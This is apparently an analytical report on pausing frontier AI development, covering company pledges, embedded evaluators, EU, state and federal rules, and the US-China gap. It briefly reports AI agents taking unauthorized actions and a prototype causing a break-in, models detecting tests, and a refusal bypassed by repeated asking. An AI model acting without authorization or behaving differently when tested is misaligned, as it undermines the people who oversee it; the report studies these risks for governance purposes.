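Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision not to wait as evidence of intent.

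Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat unspoken coordination as a violation, so public support for the same idea is weak evidence of an agreement. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it confirms direct contact, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to release models more slowly. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation if companies fear that plaintiffs will quote them for asking whether a joint pause would be legal.

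Officials also doubted the companies' motives for seeking the waiver. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits. In October the Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to organise safety talks.

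The dispute is partly about what the companies asked for. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while Law360 describes a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The companies may not need the narrow waiver. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Exchanging test methods or accident reports does not in itself limit anyone's output, but a promise to stop when a competitor's evaluation finds a dangerous capability does. Such a promise therefore needs much stronger legal protection, and officials have better reason to be suspicious of it.

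### What the companies have said and done

Companies have made many statements about slowing down, and a few of those statements have led to delays. The table leaves out OpenAI's delay of Astra in August, which an evaluation did trigger.

| 2026 | Step | Direct effect on development | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic says it would expect to pause if others verifiably did | None | Concern about AI that builds its successors |
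| July | More than 1,200 employees ask for tools to slow AI development | None | The same concern |
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic each pause some training | Pauses of several weeks at most | Incidents involving their own models |
| September | Leaders of four companies support a slower pace | None | Amodei's essay |
| September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators | None | The need to verify promises |
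| November | Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks | A decision to raise its safety standard |
| November | Anthropic adopts a waiting period for new models | 14 days for each leading model | The end of that model's training |

No company has disclosed a stop that began because a rival's evaluation fired, which is what a coordinated pause would require.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. Anthropic said a pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic wrote only that it expected to join such a pause, and because no system for verifying one existed, the statement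 did not commit it to anything. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' petition published on 28 July, asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. It asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition.

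Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 percent of each company's staff as estimated from LinkedIn. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that the text was too mild. A reader could take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests, while a signatory might mean the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and justified because it let more people sign. It also makes it hard to tell from the number of signatures what kind of slowdown the signatories would accept.

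Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents reported in late July, one of them involving Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. A condition like this is better than a fixed date because the teams cannot go back just by waiting. OpenAI also paused some training that summer after an accident of its own, so the two leading companies both stopped some work without an agreement. But each was responding to problems with its own models and decided for itself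 when to resume.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers that matter now. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

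*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the replies that followed over nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the three named a model that his company would delay or a test result that would make it stop. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they only wanted regulation that favoured them.

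In November Anthropic partly met that challenge by delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. This is probably the delay that Mills reported. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to safety projects. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

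Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the delay, so it was a general slowing rather than the result of an if-then commitment. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pre-training and be using the time for later stages of training. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause were fake. The transfer of staff makes a purely cosmetic delay less likely, but outsiders cannot tell when pre-training would otherwise have begun.

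After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. It starts automatically, so nobody has to agree on how to interpret an evaluation's results, but somebody still has to decide whether a model advances the frontier.

The direct effect of a 14-day wait is small. If a company trained a leading model every 120 days and normally started using each one immediately, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12 percent. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would lengthen it by 50 to 75 percent. The actual effect would be smaller in both cases because researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei calls the 14-day wait experimental and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

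ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's calls for a slowdown with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed. That estimate was for October, so it does not show that the steps announced in November have failed, but a six-week delay is small compared with a doubling in speed.

### Evaluators inside the company

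Anthropic's most useful step towards a joint stop may be bringing in embedded evaluators, although this does not itself stop development. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's models and processes. Amodei proposes that they check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he reports that they have started work at Anthropic.

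Evaluators with this access could check things a visiting tester cannot, such as whether a training run has really stopped or whether staff have moved it to another project. In the example with two companies, they would raise the chance of catching a cheater. They would not need the power to halt anything themselves, but they would need to be able to tell the other company promptly, because reporting only to the cheating company would not reassure its rival. Every company in the arrangement would also need such evaluators, but Anthropic can commit only itself.

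Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the idea works in banking, Amodei's example, only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators paid far less than the people around them will either apply for jobs at Anthropic or be outmatched. If they are paid as much, he thinks the money will come from people who have invested heavily in the company. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

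METR's record is somewhat better than this suggests, because Anthropic let it publish a critical review of the August risk report. But Anthropic could have vetoed that review, and it redacted much of the evidence in METR's study of automated research. Gyges is right about the lack of authority. Evaluators chosen by the company can still make cheating harder to hide, but they provide less assurance than evaluators the company cannot remove. They will also be easiest to remove when they have found something serious.

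### Whether companies should set their own pace

Karpf's larger objection is that the AI industry should not regulate itself at all. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they get in its way. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A joint slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position, so the concern about "moat-digging" applies even if everyone involved is honest.

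Amodei agrees with part of this. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes his proposals for mandatory testing and for a law that could block dangerous models. These positions answer the charge that he wants companies left alone, but he could still be accused of wanting rules that suit his own company.

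A better defence of voluntary steps is that laws take time. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September urged developers to negotiate a pacing framework at once and let third parties verify it. The letter predicted that AI would advance faster than governments could respond, though it did not present the framework as a substitute for government action. A company that slows down while waiting for a law acts more responsibly than one that uses the lack of a law as a reason to carry on.

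Companies should therefore be free to stop sooner or for longer than the law requires, and none of them needs permission to stop alone. The case for letting them decide together is much weaker, because they would be choosing how much risk the public bears and how much competition they face. A company that disliked the decision could also still leave the agreement.

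## What governments can order

A company can leave a voluntary agreement, but it has to obey the law wherever it does business. A law can require a developer to tell someone outside the company when an evaluation finds a dangerous capability, and can give that outsider the power to stop the model's release or development. The table shows how far the rules went on both points as of December 2026, and includes New York's rules, which take effect in January 2027.

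| | European Union | California | New York | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report a fired evaluation? | Yes, but usually not before release | Only in summary | Only in summary | No |
| Who receives the report? | The European Commission's AI Office | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new state office | Agencies, if the developer volunteers |
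| Who can order a release stop? | The Commission | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, under the 2026 arrangements |
| Who can order a development stop? | Nobody has an explicit power | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, under the 2026 arrangements |
| How soon must a developer report an accident? | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | No deadline |
| What is the largest fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | None |

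### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the European market. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces these duties, which have applied since August 2025. Developers must test their models with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models secure. They must address risks that arise during development as well as after release. But the article sets no thresholds and does not specify when a developer must stop development.

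A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, and Meta did not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The code's safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes close to making if-then commitments a legal duty. Companies that sign it define measurable levels of risk for each danger, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They estimate when they will have a model that passes the next level, and they leave a safety margin because testers may have missed some of a model's abilities and users may get around its safeguards. A company may continue to develop,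 sell or use a model only if it has first determined that the risks are acceptable, so the rule can stop development as well as release.

The developer still chooses the levels and decides whether the risk is acceptable, much as OpenAI did with Astra. The main difference is that the AI Office can examine the developer's reasoning. Each developer must send the office a Model Report with all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the conditions under which the developer's case for safety would no longer hold. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

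The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. If Astra's release on 3 September included Europe, the code would have allowed OpenAI to deliver the full report as late as 24 September, three weeks after customers got the model.

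Accidents have shorter deadlines. A company has two days to report that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI detected the activity behind the Hugging Face break-in on 19 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired around 24 July. But the rules might not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype.

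### What the Commission can do about a dangerous model

The Commission gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act the month before but did not change this date. Christoph describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer take action.

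As currently worded, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its general duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before requesting that a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have carried out an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may discuss the problem with the developer before making a request, and can make any promises that the developer offers legally binding. A developer that refuses a request can be fined under Article 101.

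The Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern its availability on the market. They don't include halting a training run or stopping a company's own staff from using a model. The Commission could argue that pausing training is a way to reduce risk, because the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act cover risks from development. A developer would probably dispute this in court, and if the model had never been on the market, the developer could also argue that the Act did not apply.

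The law sets no deadline for completing these steps, and the Commission has not rushed to use its new powers. On a page for companies, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it explains that the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) likewise expects the office to use its formal powers if those discussions do not resolve its concerns.

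Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but imposed no fines in the first year. That pace would be too slow for AI. If abilities double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. Binding promises, which the Commission can obtain without a long case, may therefore be more useful against a dangerous model than the threat of a fine.

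### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. An alarming test result from an unreleased model could therefore reach the state, but only as part of a summary and perhaps months later.

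SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model, but California's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own published framework. A company that promises in its framework to halt development at a certain threshold, and then carries on, has broken the law. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also change the framework, as long as they publish and explain the change within 30 days.

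New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The bill the legislature originally passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban, and there is no other ban on release in either state's law.

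The fines are small. In an earlier example, a pause cost a company $1 billion. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, so even a certain fine would cost far less than pausing. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion, but the fine alone would make pausing cheaper only if the company thought it had more than a two-thirds chance of paying the maximum. Bad publicity and lawsuits also discourage companies from breaking the law, but a regulator that can take a model off the market has much more power over a company than one that can only fine it.

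### Voluntary review in Washington

The US federal government relies on companies to cooperate. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to ArcaMax. A developer does not have to submit a model or wait for the result.

In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats complained that this oversight was unpredictable and that the standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) adds that basic questions about how the order would work remained open. Without published standards, a developer cannot predict which test results would worry the government, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike.

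On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
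2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Under the accord, evaluation results go to the company's own board, so no one is required to tell the government when an evaluation finds a dangerous capability. The accord also gives no outsider the power to stop development. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

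The accord could still make a company more likely to respond to its own tests. An auditor who reports directly to a body like OpenAI's board safety committee would help its members learn of a danger in time to intervene. The accord's effect depends largely on what the auditors have to check. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after that deadline.

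Stan (2026) reported in mid-September that Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models and AI companies a legal duty of care. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Two days later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations urged senators in a letter to let states go further than federal law. They also called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

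Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by the day of the accord. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked a separate attempt by Warner, but that two of his other bills had passed the Senate.

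### A request to stop cryptography research

In early December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and messages secure, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency reportedly also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had earlier told the government about weaknesses they had found.

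Anthropic and OpenAI responded publicly on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

These steps should help if the main danger is that existing findings will leak, but they do much less if the danger is what further research will uncover. The companies were able to choose between the two because the NSA had reportedly made a request rather than given an order. A power to block releases would not have changed this, since the research took place inside the companies.

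It is also unclear whether a halt would have been the right response. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for disclosing discoveries carefully but not slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If others will find the same weaknesses, defenders need time to replace vulnerable systems, and further research can help them decide what to replace first. A government that can order a stop therefore also needs the power to restrict who sees a result, or to require a company to share it with defenders, in cases where the work should continue.

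### Proposals for a power to stop

Several federal proposals would give the government more information but not the power to stop a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft from June 2026, would largely follow the state laws, including their confidential reporting of risks from models that companies use internally. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes legislation under which federally licensed private auditors would look for critical safety incidents. A developer that failed to report a hazard the auditors found would face a $1 million penalty.

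Other bills would make testing compulsory. In July, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a mandatory secure environment for testing the most advanced models before release. The law firm King & Spalding analyses a bill that would give the NSA 21 days to test a model, with access to the model and the software needed to run it. But a developer could release the model even if the NSA had not finished. The bill also sets no consequence for an alarming result and no procedure for settling disagreements over results.

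In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. Outside experts would test every model above a certain level of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to report incidents promptly. Amodei says he favoured transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear, so a law might have demanded the wrong tests. He thought Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the risks were now real enough for binding rules.

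Unlike Anthropic's own policy, the proposal covers cyberattacks. It has no provision for stopping development, although Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might eventually need much tougher rules, closer to those for nuclear materials.

In November, Amodei went further and proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits would make Anthropic's voluntary waiting period a legal requirement, which Amodei recommends setting at 60 to 90 days.

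A waiting period would start automatically and give outsiders time to test the model before it speeds up further research, though even 90 days would be too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. If the period also ended automatically, the developer could go ahead despite an alarming result unless someone had the power to extend the wait.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

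| Proposal | What would start the stop | What would stop |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days of NSA testing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A finding that a model is unsafe | Release |
| Amodei, June | Unacceptable risk, based on outside tests | Release |
| Amodei, November | The end of a leading model's training | Use of the model to build its successors |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The law itself | Development of advanced AI |

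Even under a ban, officials would have to evaluate systems to find out whether they had the forbidden traits. The law would attach heavier consequences to the results than any safety framework does.

### Whether officials would misuse the power

An official who can block a model can also use that power to punish a company or help its rival. Amodei's own company could be a target. His proposal would require it to get permission from the president's administration, and Basu describes him as a "bogeyman" to the president's supporters. Amodei wants to limit the power to the four dangers, base decisions on outside assessments, and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would also help.

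These protections would not remove the risk, but a voluntary system carries it too. Officials can already pressure companies in private, and the senators' complaint in August was about unpredictable decisions and opaque standards. A company has a better chance of challenging a formal order with written reasons than an informal warning that it cannot safely ignore.

### Whether agencies could keep up

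Amodei describes American politics as very slow. Passing a law does not solve this problem, as the staffing of the EU's AI Office shows. Christoph considers the unit that oversees the riskiest models small for its task, and cites a recommendation to expand supervision of general-purpose AI to at least 160 staff by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. They also urged the Commission to copy the UK AI Security Institute, which hired leading researchers from AI companies by recruiting quickly and paying well above normal government salaries.

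A regulator does not have to be as fast as a developer if the law makes the developer wait. At the recent pace, abilities grow by about 14 percent in 21 days, so a model would not be badly outdated by the end of a three-week review. But the law has to specify what happens if the review is late. If the developer can go ahead anyway, as under the bill with NSA testing, it has little reason to help an understaffed agency finish. If the developer has to keep waiting, the agency can delay a harmless model by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the model on hold until the review is finished, but let a court release it if the agency misses its deadline without a good reason.

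### Whether the rules would protect large companies

Large companies can afford testing and audits more easily than small ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that earned $100 million. This gives some support to the complaint that leading developers want regulation to keep out competitors.

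Lawmakers can reduce the problem by covering only the most capable models. The people who led the drafting of the code assumed that the strictest duties would apply to between five and 15 companies. But they warned that the Act's threshold for training compute might soon cover hundreds of models, including many that were no longer near the frontier. Regulators would have to keep updating the threshold.

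California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That protects small companies, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A better rule would apply the same threshold to every developer and have the government pay for some of a small company's tests.

### Whether the tests could support a legal order

A regulator that blocks a model may have to defend its evidence in court, and the evidence from evaluations is often weak. Tests stop being informative once models score near the maximum, models can detect that they are being tested, and even a fairly accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If the law requires the regulator to prove that a model is dangerous, as the EU's standard of "serious and substantiated concern" partly does, a developer with good lawyers could keep a model with ambiguous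 test results on the market for a long time.

The law could instead put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Code of Practice does. The regulator could then refuse permission if the developer did not provide evidence of safety. When no available test can rule out the danger, the regulator would have to accept good safeguards as evidence.

A first alarm from an evaluation could justify a legal hold of a few weeks on release and wide internal use. The regulator could extend the hold only if independent testers confirmed the result. The hold would have to cover internal use because two of the most serious problems of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and the cryptography findings, arose before any product was on sale.

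Legal consequences would also give developers a stronger reason to test badly, which is the best argument for compulsory outside testing. The Code of Practice has a useful rule for evaluators who publish findings on models already on the market. A company normally cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report. Extending that rule to unreleased models would be harder, because some findings would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Evaluators could still send those findings to the regulator in confidence when they send them to the company.

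## When the next developer is in another country

A government can order a stop only where its law applies. If an evaluation leads every American developer to stop training, a developer in China can continue. Once the stop has lasted longer than the American lead, the dangerous capability will probably exist anyway, in a company that American regulators can't inspect.

### How far behind the other developers are

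Outsiders cannot measure that lead directly, because developers in both countries have models they have not released. Most estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on their own hardware. The best open-weight model comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the comparison is also a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

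Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight model's score on a general index and looked back to the first day a public closed model had reached it. Epoch AI averaged the gap on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated it from METR's time horizons. Two estimates cover hacking: Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

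| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | Several | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of software tasks | Several | 4.4 months |
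| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (China) | Almost 7 months |

The size of the gap depends on the date of the estimate. Raschka's gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, and it will shrink again when a better open-weight model appears.

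The choice of test matters more. In August, GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that test a Chinese model was ahead, yet on Epoch AI's hacking index the same model was about half a year behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores on the index come from only a few tests. Comparisons over several years are harder still, because every benchmark suits the models of its own period, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

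These figures cover only public models. The American companies' unreleased models are well ahead of their public ones, so the real lead may be longer, but Chinese developers may be holding models back too. A government planning a stop could reasonably count on three to seven months. It should not assume that the lead is the same for every dangerous capability.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

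The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, improve its filters, ban users or withdraw it. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. People can copy the files to private machines, pass them on and train the model not to refuse. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply without retraining by asking again a few times.

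If an evaluation first detects a dangerous capability after a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer fully stop the release. This is a serious problem because better tools can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed, as they did with GPT-4 Turbo. If this happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could stop distributing the model and hold back the next one, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it. The finding would mainly be useful for warning defenders.

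Defenders may not have long to act on such a warning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users.

Open-weight models also limit what a release stop on a closed model can achieve. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners in June 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot, had published the model's weights about five months after the restriction. The value of the restriction depends on how many flaws defenders repaired in those five months.

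Chinese developers sometimes restrict releases too. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but by October Epoch AI was listing it as the best open-weight model for hacking. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open weights over the summer but decided against it. An American ban could not have removed the copies people already had.

### Three views on slowing down

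Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks democracies can slow down by as much as their lead allows. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that if they slow by more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk". Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls.

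Export controls fit this plan because a longer lead leaves more room to slow down. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Anthropic attributes this advantage to export controls and to American and allied innovation. According to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's case, Chinese models are closer to American ones than one would expect from these figures, partly because of smuggled chips and access to American computing power in foreign data centres.

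Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, but a country with a six-month lead can delay its own progress by only six months before its rival catches up. If it slows to half speed, it loses its lead after a year. A gentler slowdown takes longer to use up the lead but gains no more delay. For Amodei's plan to gain a year or two, democracies would need a much longer lead or China's cooperation, unless Chinese developers depend so much on American advances that they would slow down as well.

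David Sacks and other technology figures stress that slowing down lets adversaries, who do not share the same safety concerns, catch up. Amodei accepts that rivals would catch up, so the dispute is mainly about whether to give up some of the lead for safety. Sacks's argument is strong against a long stop by one country, though a country gains little by being first to build a model it cannot control. The argument is much weaker against a short stop, such as OpenAI's 27-day delay in releasing Astra, which was less than a third of the shortest gap in the table.

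The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks both views underestimate how much time is needed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, he wants development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States looks for ways to slow China down.

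Lifland estimates that the current proposals would cause only short delays. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training would set back dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use new models in AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two months. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they would have to be many times too low for such measures to provide years of delay.

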